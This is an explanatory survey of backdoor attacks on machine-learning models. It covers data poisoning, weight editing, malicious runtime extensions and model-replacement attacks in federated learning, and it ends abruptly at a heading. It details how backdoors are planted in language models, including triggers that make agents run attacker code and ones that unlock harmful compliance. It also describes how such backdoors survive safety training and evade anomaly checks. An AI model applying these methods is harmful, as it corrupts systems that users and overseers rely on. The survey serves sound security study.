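# Backdoor attacks on machine-learning models in distributed networks, and detection shared among nodes

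## Backdoors and distributed networks: the basic concepts

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when an input carries a particular signal, called the trigger. The model then gives an output that an attacker chose in advance, called the target output. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. Backdoors are also called "Trojans", as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) note in their survey, *Backdoor Learning*.

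In the standard early example, *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a classifier of US street signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on images without a sticker fell by less than 1%, so a buyer who tested it in the usual way would have found nothing wrong.

Machines in a network, called nodes, now often train a model together or run copies of the same model. A single dishonest node can plant a backdoor that reaches all the others, and each honest node can observe only part of what happens. Researchers are therefore increasingly studying whether nodes that share their measurements can find a backdoor that none of them could find alone.

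### The two conditions

Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an input with correct label $y$, and $D$ the distribution of ordinary inputs. Write $x \oplus \tau$ for the input with trigger $\tau$ applied, and $t$ for the target output. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, a study of backdoor detection among nodes that have no central server, define a backdoored model by two conditions:

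$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x)=y] \approx 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x\oplus\tau)=t] \approx 1.$$

The probability in the first condition is the clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. The probability in the second is almost the attack success rate (ASR), but it needs a correction. An input that already belongs to the target class should receive the label $t$ with or without a backdoor, so it is no evidence of an attack. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of backdoors that several attackers plant together, leave such inputs out:

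$$\text{ASR} = P_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x\oplus\tau)=t \mid y\neq t].$$

Excluding test images that already belong to the target class can lower the measured attack success rate (ASR) considerably. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a study of privacy leaks and poisoning in jointly trained image models, the test set holds 5,000 images and the target output is "donut". The experimenters add the trigger to the 4,500 images that do not show donuts and count how many the model then labels "donut". If they had used all 5,000, a perfect model with no backdoor would have had an ASR of 10%, because it would have correctly labelled the 500 donuts.

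An attack can be worthwhile even if neither probability is close to 1. Gu and colleagues suppose that the user accepts a model once its accuracy on a held-out validation set reaches some threshold, so the attacker only has to meet that threshold. For the ASR, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well after even one round of training, reasoning that a security hole is dangerous even when nobody can exploit it every time. *BadNets* also allows a looser goal, which is to cause any wrong answer on a triggered input, but most later work and all the definitions above assume a fixed target output.

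Anyone with labelled inputs can estimate clean accuracy, but measuring the attack success rate (ASR) requires the trigger, which at first only the attacker has.

*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) divides triggers into two main forms, artificial and semantic. The attacker adds an artificial trigger to the input, such as a white square in the corner of an image. A semantic trigger is a feature that inputs can already have. In examples from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a model labels all purple cars, or all cars with a racing stripe, as birds. Because nobody needs to add a semantic trigger, the ASR is the share of inputs with that feature, outside the target class, that receive the target output. The two forms can overlap. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) cites earlier attacks whose triggers were glasses or scarves worn in front of the camera.

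### Adversarial examples, poisoning and ordinary error

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model trained without tampering gives a wrong output. Gu and colleagues regard such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas a backdoor is put there by an attacker. According to Li and colleagues, an attacker making an adversarial example has to query the trained model many times to find an alteration that works. An attacker using a backdoor already knows the trigger, but had to interfere with training to make it work.

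Backdoors do not always have the advantage over adversarial alterations. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that an attacker with a pixel-pattern trigger must corrupt the training and also alter each input at the time of use, while an adversarial alteration achieves the same result without the first step. They argue that backdoors are more dangerous because of semantic triggers. If an attacker wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign, he cannot alter the images from the cars' cameras, so with adversarial alterations he would have to visibly change hundreds of billboards. A backdoor from training would make every deployed copy of the model misread the advertisement with no further action. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, writes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that only backdoor attacks require control of both training data and test data. Backdoors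 triggered by patches or inserted words do require both, but one triggered by an existing billboard hardly requires control of the test data.

Untargeted poisoning also corrupts training, but it aims to make the model worse in general. NIST classes it as an attack on availability and a backdoor as a violation of integrity. Byzantine attacks, in which nodes send bad values to stop joint training from settling on a good model, have a similar aim to untargeted poisoning. Both kinds of attack lower clean accuracy if they succeed, so a test on labelled data can reveal them. A backdoor can succeed without lowering it much. In *Federated Art Chase*, with plain averaging of updates, the backdoor's ASR rose steadily as the attack grew stronger, while final clean accuracy stayed within 0.8 percentage points of that of a model trained without an attack.

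A clean model will sometimes produce the target output by mistake. In the same experiments, an unattacked model labelled 3 of 500 circles as donuts, a background rate of 0.6%. An ASR means little without a baseline from an unattacked model on the same triggered inputs, because an odd-looking patch might confuse that model too.

### Three arrangements of nodes

In federated learning, a central server coordinates training across nodes called clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. For example, many phones can train a shared model that suggests the next word on the keyboard. Each phone sends the server only model updates, so what people type, including passwords, stays on the phone.

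One round runs as follows.

1. The server picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends them the current model, that is, its weights $w_t$, the numbers that determine what the model does.
2. Each chosen client $k$ trains this model on its own $n_k$ examples and arrives at new weights $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. The clients send their new weights to the server.
4. The server averages them in proportion to the amount of data behind each:

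$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k\in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n_{S_t}=\sum_{k\in S_t} n_k.$$

If one client trained on 600 examples and another on 200, their weights are multiplied by 3/4 and 1/4 and then added. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit classifiers weight by weight did not give a useful model when the two had started from different random weights. When both started from the same weights and then trained on different data, the average did better on the full training set than either of them. Sending every client the same $w_t$ gives them this common start in each round.

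Bagdasaryan and colleagues use a variant in which clients return only the change they made. With $N$ clients in all, $m$ of them chosen in the round, $G^t$ the shared model and $L_i^{t+1}$ the model of client $i$ after training, the server computes

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1}-G^t\right).$$

The server sets $\eta$, which controls how far the shared model moves in one round. At $\eta = N/m$, the new shared model is the plain average of the $m$ client models. With 10 of 100 clients chosen and $\eta = 1$, each chosen client's change is multiplied by only 1/100, but the formula doesn't limit how large that change can be.

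Decentralised learning has no server, so each node exchanges models directly with its neighbours in a communication graph. Hospitals might train a scan classifier this way if none of them wanted to entrust the process to a central party. Decentralised training can also be faster. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, observed that a server must communicate with all $n$ nodes, while even the busiest node in a decentralised network communicates only with its neighbours. On slow connections they measured speed-ups of up to ten times.

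In round $t$, node $i$ holds its own model $\theta_i^t$. It trains this model on local data to obtain an intermediate model $\theta_i^{t+1/2}$, sends that to its neighbours, receives theirs, and takes a weighted average:

$$\theta_i^{t+1} = \sum_{j} W_{ij}\,\theta_j^{t+1/2}, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij}=1.$$

Biswas and colleagues use this form. $W_{ij}$ measures how much node $j$ can affect node $i$, and it is zero unless the two are neighbours or $i=j$. A hospital with two neighbours and equal weights gives its own model and each neighbour's model a weight of one third. The 2017 algorithm averages before the local training step, but the order does not affect its mathematical guarantees. Each node ends a round with its own model rather than a single shared one, though in honest training the models become more similar over time.

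In the remaining arrangement, many nodes run copies of a finished model. For example, a carmaker installs the same road-sign classifier in every car it sells, and each car is a node. There is no training round and no averaging formula. If the original model had a backdoor, so does every copy, and the same trigger works on all of them. The cars can share observations of the model in use.

### Data that differ from node to node

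Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. The data on different nodes are rarely IID, because one person's photographs or one hospital's patients are not a random sample of all photographs or patients. Data whose distribution differs from node to node are called non-IID.

| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Node A | 90 | 10 |
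| Node B | 10 | 90 |

A random split of the 200 images would give each node roughly 50 cats and 50 dogs. Because the actual split is uneven, the nodes will measure different accuracies even for a harmless model. If a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 80% of dogs, node A should measure a clean accuracy of about 93.5% and node B about 81.5%, while the accuracy on the pooled data is 87.5%.

McMahan and colleagues state the condition in terms of loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Let $F_k(w)$ be the average loss of model $w$ on client $k$'s data, and $f(w)$ its average loss on all clients' data. If the data is dealt to clients at random, the expected value of $F_k(w)$ equals $f(w)$. In the non-IID case, $F_k$ may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$, so a client can improve the model on its own data while making it worse for the others.

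In a test of one distributed training method under harsh conditions, 60,000 handwritten digits were sorted by label and cut into 200 blocks, and each of 100 clients received two blocks. Most clients then had examples of only two digits. Training still succeeded, but it took longer. With one choice of settings, the shared model needed 34 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on IID data and 350 rounds on the sorted data.

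Backdoor detection can raise a false alarm when an honest node has unbalanced data. Biswas and colleagues note that a node whose data consist mostly of one class sends updates that push the model towards that class, and a neighbour may mistake those updates for a backdoor.

### Who the attacker may be

An attacker's position determines what he can change.

| Attacker | Can touch | Cannot touch |
|---|---|---|
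| Data supplier | The training examples it provides and usually their labels | The training procedure, the weights |
| Model supplier | The data, the training procedure and the weights | The user's private validation data, the system around the model |
| Participating node | Its own data, its own training, the update it sends | The data, training and averaging of honest parties |
| Colluding nodes | The same for every member, and a common plan | The data, training and averaging of honest parties |

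A data supplier has the weakest position, because the user still runs the training and, as Li and colleagues observe, can clean the data first. Some data suppliers do not control the labels either, such as when the user has the examples labelled elsewhere.

Model suppliers include anyone who offers a trained model for download and cloud companies that train models to order. A cloud company has slightly less freedom to alter the model, because a customer who specified the network's structure would notice a different one. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes downloading a model as common among non-experts who want to avoid training. Retraining a downloaded model for a new task does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US sign classifier on Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced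 its accuracy by 25% on average.

A participating node belongs to the network and takes part in training. Its owner may be the attacker, or malware may have taken over its software. Bagdasaryan and colleagues contrast attacks from such a node with ordinary data poisoning, where the attacker needs a significant share of the training data. A malicious client has few examples but controls its own training. It can choose its training settings, edit the weights before sending them, and change its method from one round to the next. It does not control the server's averaging rule. In decentralised learning, however, a malicious node does its own averaging, and Biswas and colleagues consider one that ignores the models it receives so that they don't dilute its backdoor.

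Collusion among nodes may arise in ordinary ways. In *SoK*, Lian and colleagues mention a fleet of compromised devices, conspiring organisations, and Sybil identities, which are many false participants under one operator. Biswas and colleagues assume that colluders share one trigger and one target output, and know the whole communication graph and how the defence works, but have no access to honest nodes' data. To outsiders, colluders seem to follow the protocol and send an update in every round. When other nodes ask about a suspicious update, colluders can lie to shield another colluder or frame an honest node.

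## How a backdoor is put into a single model

An attacker who only supplies training data can plant a backdoor through data poisoning. The attacker puts examples in the training set that pair the trigger with the target output, and the victim trains on them as usual.

### Poisoning the training data

Much of the later work on data poisoning builds on *BadNets*. In that paper, Gu and colleagues began with a classifier of handwritten digits and worked in four steps.

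1. Choose a random share of the training images.
2. Copy them, and brighten one pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy.
3. Replace the label of each copy with the one the attacker wants.
4. Add the copies to the training set and train the network on everything together.

The experiments covered every pairing of a true digit with a wrong target digit, 90 attacks in all. In each attack, at least 99.91% of the triggered test images received the target label. The error rate on clean images, 0.5% without an attack, rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell slightly. Some attacks converged only after the training settings were adjusted. A model supplier can make that adjustment but a data supplier cannot, so the results may overstate what an attacker who supplies only data can achieve.

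Their road-sign classifier was trained on 8,612 images. Depending on which of three stickers served as the trigger, it labelled between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% without an attack, 89.3% with a yellow square as the trigger, 90.2% with a flower and 87.1% with a picture of a bomb. With the bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that a user might have noticed by checking each class separately.

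### Why clean accuracy survives

Training on the mixed data minimises a loss with two terms. Let $\ell$ be the penalty for a wrong output, $\theta$ the weights, and $\varepsilon$ the poisoned share of the final training set:

$$L(\theta)=\underbrace{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]}_{\text{clean term}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x\oplus\tau),t)\big]}_{\text{triggered term}}.$$

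If the attacker adds triggered copies of a tenth of the original images, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

Both terms can be small at once because they concern different inputs. In the digit images the bottom right corner was always dark, so a rule such as "if that corner is bright, answer $t$" never affects a clean image. The rule is also easy to learn, since the trigger looks the same every time while handwriting varies. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of the digit network that responded specifically to the trigger. In the road-sign network they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present. If a trigger were common in ordinary images with other labels, the two terms would conflict, and the attacker would have to give up some clean accuracy or some ASR.

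Even poison that does conflict with the clean data may do little damage in small amounts. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, considered a model at a minimum of a smooth clean loss. A small poisoned share moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so to first order this movement costs nothing, and the increase in clean loss is

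$$\Delta(\varepsilon)\approx C\varepsilon^2.$$

The constant $C$ depends on how strongly the poison pulls on the weights and how steeply the clean loss rises around the minimum. Under this formula, reducing the poisoned share from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the damage a hundredfold. Halder and colleagues trained language models on partly corrupted text and found that the damage did not follow this square law. The best-fitting exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. Their experiments measured general damage without a trigger, so the results apply only to the clean term.

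### A worked example

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta; that is, they trained the finished model further on a small dataset. The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when it was given the trigger, a phrase of three Latin words.

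The dataset had 1,000 examples. The experimenters poisoned 100 of them, each with a harmful request that contained the trigger and a compliant answer. Another 100 had harmful requests without the trigger, answered with refusals, and the remaining 800 were harmless. The refusals trained the model to change its behaviour only when the trigger was present.

The original model had refused all the harmful requests. After fine-tuning, the model complied with 96% of them when they carried the trigger and refused 100% when they did not. It refused 93% when they carried a different phrase that resembled the trigger.

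On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the original model scored 95% and the poisoned model 75%. The backdoor did not cause this drop, because a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples with no poison scored only 50%. Part of the drop came from the answer format, since the fine-tuned models tended to explain an answer instead of giving its letter. Each score is based on only 100 questions. To test fairly whether a backdoor has damaged a model's ordinary abilities, a tester needs a comparison model with the same training but no poison, which someone who has simply received a model does not usually have.

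### Editing the weights or the architecture

A model supplier can change the weights directly. Gu and colleagues did this to strengthen a backdoor they had already planted by poisoning. They found the neurons in the US road-sign classifier that responded only to the trigger, multiplied the weights leading into them, and retrained the classifier on Swedish signs. With a factor of 20, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs was 45.1%, compared with 70.2% for a classifier derived from an honest US model. This is the 25% reduction mentioned earlier. Without strengthening, accuracy on triggered signs was 61.6%. Strengthening also lowered accuracy on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%.

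Attackers can also create a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compares BadEdit, which does this to language models, with backdoors created by training on poisoned film reviews.

Changing the architecture is simpler in principle. Gu and colleagues sketch a design in which one network classifies the input, a second detects the trigger, and a final layer replaces the classifier's answer when the trigger is present. They did not build it, because their attacker had to return a network with the structure that the customer had ordered. Instead, they used poisoning to fit the trigger detector into that structure. An attacker does not face this constraint when the user downloads a model together with its structure.

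### Compromised training software

An attacker who controls none of the data, weights or architecture may still control some of the software that does the training. Training programs use a runtime, a library such as ONNX Runtime or PyTorch, to carry out calculations on the hardware. Runtimes accept extensions from outside suppliers so that they can work with many kinds of chip. For speed, some extensions have direct access to the numbers in memory, including the weights and the gradients used to update them.

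Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, built a malicious extension of this kind. To plant a backdoor, the attacker still has to get at least one poisoned image, marked with a faint signal, into the training data. The extension recognises the signal during training and greatly increases that image's influence on the model. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, for two triggers, a white square and a slight warping of the whole image.

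| Poisoned share | White square | White square, with extension | Warp | Warp, with extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.7% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 62.2% | 99.1% | 75.3% | 99.4% |
| 0.5% | 0.9% | 98.0% | 10.1% | 98.2% |
| One image | 0.3% | 97.2% | 3.2% | 97.7% |

With the extension, one poisoned image is enough to implant the backdoor, whereas without it the backdoor almost disappears at a poisoned share of 0.5%. On two image sets with more classes, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a single image with the white square gave an ASR of 94.7% and 92.9%, respectively. Clean accuracy fell by less than 2%.

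Anyone auditing the training data would have to find that one image, and the finished network has the same structure as a clean one. Five malware scanners did not flag the extension either. The public rule sets contain no rules for this kind of attack, so Rahaman and colleagues do not count this as a failure of the scanners.

The attacker needs both an installed extension and an entry in the training data. Attackers have gained the first kind of access before. Rahaman and colleagues cite the compromise of LiteLLM, a package for developers who work with language models. An extension's reach also depends on the runtime, and ONNX Runtime exposes more during training than PyTorch does. The experimenters ran the attack first as a script and then inside ONNX Runtime, and got identical results. Both runs used the same starting models, data order and random seed, so the matching results show that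 the attack works inside real software but are not an independent replication.

A malicious extension can also alter a clean model's outputs while the model is in use. The backdoor is then only in the software, so inspecting the weights would not reveal it. Rahaman and colleagues mention other routes through software. For example, a compiler, which converts a model into a form the hardware can run, can introduce small numerical differences that turn a harmless model into a backdoored one. As a defence, they suggest repeating a sample of training steps on an independent system and comparing the results, although harmless rounding differences make the comparison harder.

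### Forms of trigger

For a patch, the operation written above as $x\oplus\tau$ is

$$x\oplus\tau=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\tau,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching pixels and $m$ is a mask, equal to 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. Fractional values of $m$ give a blended trigger. With $m=0.1$ everywhere, each pixel is nine parts original image and one part pattern, so the trigger is faint but covers the whole picture.

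| Trigger | What changes in the input | What has to happen when the model is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A few pixels in one place | Somebody adds the patch to the image or places a sticker in the scene |
| Blend | Every pixel, slightly | Somebody edits the image file |
| Warp | The geometry of the image, slightly | Somebody edits the image file |
| Semantic feature | Nothing | An input with the feature turns up |
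| Word or phrase | Some added text | The text reaches the model in a prompt, web page or file |

A less visible trigger can be easier to teach. In the CIFAR-10 results above, without the extension, the warp had a higher ASR than the white square at every poisoned share. The white square's ASR there was also much lower than that of the bright pixels on Gu and colleagues' digits, so an ASR from one dataset is a poor guide to the ASR on another.

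Triggers in text can take forms other than fixed words. Souly and colleagues list earlier attacks triggered by a sentence structure, a writing style, punctuation marks or a mention of events after the model's release. A rare phrase is unlikely to trigger the backdoor by accident, but the attacker has to get it into the model's input, whereas a trigger that occurs in ordinary text may appear there without the attacker's help.

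*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) compared the two kinds of text trigger in models that operate a computer by writing commands. Each trigger was meant to make the model write a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker. One trigger was a string of characters that does not occur in normal text. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a machine at that company could supply by itself. In the largest model, with 4 billion weights, the file paths had an ASR of 92.7% and the rare string only 10.5%. The paths in the test were different from those in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned a general feature rather than a list of paths.

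These figures count a prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a chance of about 8% would produce the 92.7% figure. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a model in use meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The prompts for the two triggers also differed. The file paths appeared in users' own requests, while the rare string appeared in extra text attached to a task, so the difference in prompts may explain part of the gap.

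### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn from huge amounts of text, much of it taken from the public web. Anyone who can publish on the web could therefore supply training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining dataset.

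Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. That assumption makes larger models look safer, because developers usually train them on more text. A model with 13 billion weights would typically train on about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Poisoning 0.1% of them would take 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

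Their study, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random through the training text. Each one contained normal text, then the trigger, then gibberish. They trained 72 models in total, three for each configuration.

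An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores high. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 or 500 in models of every size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

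One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution by clean text. Dilution also seems to matter little by itself, since the attack worked about equally well on the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models when they were trained on half and on double the usual amount of clean text.

They found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The ASR depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. When they packed many poisoned samples into the same training step, the backdoor required more of them. They suggest that the model must be trained on poisoned data in a certain number of separate steps, but they did not test this directly.

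Fine-tuning gave similar results. Using OpenAI's public service, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the ASR of the language-switching backdoor passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. With $\beta$ poisoned samples among $n$ examples, they fitted the formula

$$\text{ASR}=\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}.$$

At $\beta=50$ the formula gives about 97% for 1,000 examples and 95% for 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same data, so this one is best used as a summary of the trend within that range.

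Anthropic limits the claim to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The models in the pretraining experiments had at most 13 billion weights, and the results do not show that 250 documents would be enough for a much larger model or a more complicated target output. The experiments also used models that developers had not yet trained as assistants.

No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest later test, by Hu and colleagues, varied the poisoned share instead of holding the number of poisoned documents fixed. All their models trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison in the main experiments. With the ordinary file paths as the trigger, the ASR was 13.1% for a model with 600 million weights, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for one with 4 billion. All three had the same amount of poison and almost the same clean text, so the difference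 comes from model size, which supports the idea that larger models learn a backdoor more readily.

Hu and colleagues also tested much smaller shares of poison, and the largest model still sometimes produced the attacker's command when poison made up 0.0005% of the training text. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents of the earlier study. But the backdoor was far from reliable at that level, so an attacker may need more documents when the target output is more demanding than gibberish.

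### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Clean data contain no triggers, so training on them tends to have little effect on the weights that respond to one. In the extreme case, a neuron that responds to the trigger outputs zero on every clean input. In most common networks, its weights then have a gradient of zero, so training does not change them. Real backdoors are seldom so separate from the rest of the model, so clean training can partly weaken them.

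Gu and colleagues' Swedish road-sign classifier was close to the extreme case. The user in their scenario retrained only the last layers of the US model, a common way to save time. The neurons that detected the sticker were in the earlier, unchanged layers, so they still responded to the sticker on Swedish signs.

The best-known early result for language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, who used fine-tuning to put two backdoors into an Anthropic Claude model. Both survived standard safety training. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, worked best against them, especially in smaller models. Because the backdoors were added by fine-tuning, the work did not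 show whether backdoors from poisoned web data in pretraining would also survive.

Souly and colleagues found that their own backdoors were fairly fragile. When they continued pretraining Pythia on clean text, the ASR fell slowly. They then trained models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 such examples reduced the ASR in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and longer training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. The backdoor's target output was German text, so these examples directly opposed it. Developers who already train their models to refuse harmful requests might remove a backdoor for harmful compliance in the same way. They are less likely to train on examples that oppose an unusual target output, such as one particular command.

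Later experiments by Hu and colleagues show that a backdoor from pretraining can survive three further stages of clean training: supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. For the largest model and the ordinary file paths, the ASR after each stage was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7%, respectively. It had been low immediately after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format of users' requests, so a test at that point would have greatly underestimated the backdoor.

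The wording of the poison also affects whether the backdoor survives. Some of Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents showed the backdoor in a conversation between a user and an assistant, while others stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose. The prose documents left a backdoor at least as strong in every comparison, and usually much stronger. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can teach a model how to use its tools without correcting what it has learned about when to use them. The models lost no measurable ability at any stage, and on ordinary requests without the trigger they produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

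*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite effect of model size. Its experiments used poisoned online discussions, without a trigger, to make models prefer one named entity to another. Supervised fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. These models were smaller than most of Hu and colleagues', which may explain part of the difference. The lack of a trigger may also matter, because a changed preference can show up in ordinary answers, where clean training can correct it, while a backdoor stays inactive during that training.

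Attackers can also make a backdoor more likely to survive later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) includes a method for doing this in software-writing models when the attacker never sees the developer's data. If the training software is compromised, retraining on the same system may not remove the backdoor. Rahaman and colleagues note that a malicious extension could plant its hidden behaviour again during the last stage of fine-tuning, so the owner would have to do that stage on separate machines.

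## How a malicious client backdoors a model shared through a server

A malicious client in federated learning can poison its own training data just as a data supplier can, but the server then averages its update with all the others. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this attack, averaging cancelled most of the backdoored model's contribution, and the rest quickly faded from the shared model. The backdoor formed only if the server chose the attacker often, and even then it formed slowly.

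A model with a single parameter shows the difficulty. Suppose that ten equally weighted clients take part in a round, the parameter is now 1.0, and the attacker wants it to be 1.5. The nine honest clients leave it at 1.0. If the attacker sends 1.5, the server computes

$$\frac{9\times 1.0+1.5}{10}=1.05.$$

Only a tenth of the intended change survives.

### Model replacement

The attacker can undo the dilution by multiplying the change before sending it. The intended change is 0.5, so the attacker multiplies it by ten and sends $1.0+5.0=6.0$. The average is then

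$$\frac{9\times 1.0+6.0}{10}=1.5.$$

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement, because the attacker's model takes the place of the shared one in a single round. The same arithmetic applies to every weight of a full-sized model. Let $X$ be the backdoored model that the attacker wants everyone to have. Putting $X$ in place of $G^{t+1}$ in their averaging formula, and solving for the model that the attacker must send, gives

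$$\tilde L_m^{t+1}=G^t+\frac{N}{\eta}\,(X-G^t)-\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(L_i^{t+1}-G^t\right).$$

The last term is the sum of the honest clients' changes. The attacker cannot see it, so they leave it out. This works best late in training, when honest changes mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data and roughly cancel. If the nine honest clients in the example had each raised the parameter by 0.3, as they might early in training, the scaled attack would have produced 1.77 instead of 1.5.

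The scaling factor is $N/\eta$, which equals 10 in the example. If the server weights clients by how much data they have, the factor is the total data in the round divided by the attacker's data, as *Attack of the Tails* (2020) sets out. A client with 200 of the round's 800 examples would multiply its change by four.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks. In one, 100 clients trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, and the backdoor made the model label cars with a certain feature as birds. In the other, about 83,000 Reddit users stood in for phone owners training a model to predict the next word. The backdoor made this model complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". One malicious client, selected for only one round, immediately raised the ASR to almost 100% without affecting clean accuracy. Poisoned data without scaling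 produced no backdoor under the same conditions.

The image results are based on only three held-out images. The experimenters measured the ASR on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them, and arranged the data so that only the attacker had training images with the feature. The model clearly learned to recognise variations of those three images, but the test is weaker evidence of how it would treat green cars in general.

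An attacker with more clients gets more chances to submit a malicious update. In the word-prediction task, the server chose 100 clients per round, so with 8 malicious clients among 80,000 it would choose one of them about once in 100 rounds. That was enough for an average ASR of 50% over 100 rounds. Data poisoning needed far more clients for a similar effect, but the paper gives 400 in its introduction and 2.5% of all clients, or 2,000, in its results. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as a data poisoner with 20%.

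One update can also carry several backdoors. When the attacker planted ten sentences at once, the shared model reached an attack success rate of at least 90% on each, and its clean accuracy fell by less than 1%.

The attacker does not need the exact scaling factor. In the word-prediction task, where full replacement required a factor of 100, smaller factors still gave a high ASR and larger ones did not ruin the shared model. Scaling helped less in *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), where multiplying the weights by 5 or 10 raised the ASR only slightly and lowered clean accuracy.

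The main weakness of model replacement is the size of the update. In the one-parameter example, the honest clients send changes of zero and the attacker sends a change of 5.0, so a server that can inspect individual updates could easily spot the attacker's. The server could also clip updates, which means shrinking any that exceed a set size. According to *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), clipping stops an attacker who ignores the size of the update. An attacker who stays within the limit can still make progress, but more slowly. With a limit of 1.0 in the example, the parameter would move only to 1.1 in one round, and the attacker would need to take part in at least five rounds to move it to 1.5.

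Some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined update. The server then cannot tell that one client sent a change of 5.0. Even where the server does see individual updates, honest clients with non-IID data send very different ones, which gives the attacker some room. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use that room by training the malicious model on a loss with two parts:

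$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{ano}}.$$

The term $\mathcal L_{\text{class}}$ is the loss on a mix of clean and triggered examples, as in ordinary data poisoning. The term $\mathcal L_{\text{ano}}$ is small when the model looks normal by whatever measure the attacker expects the server to use, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

### How long the backdoor lasts

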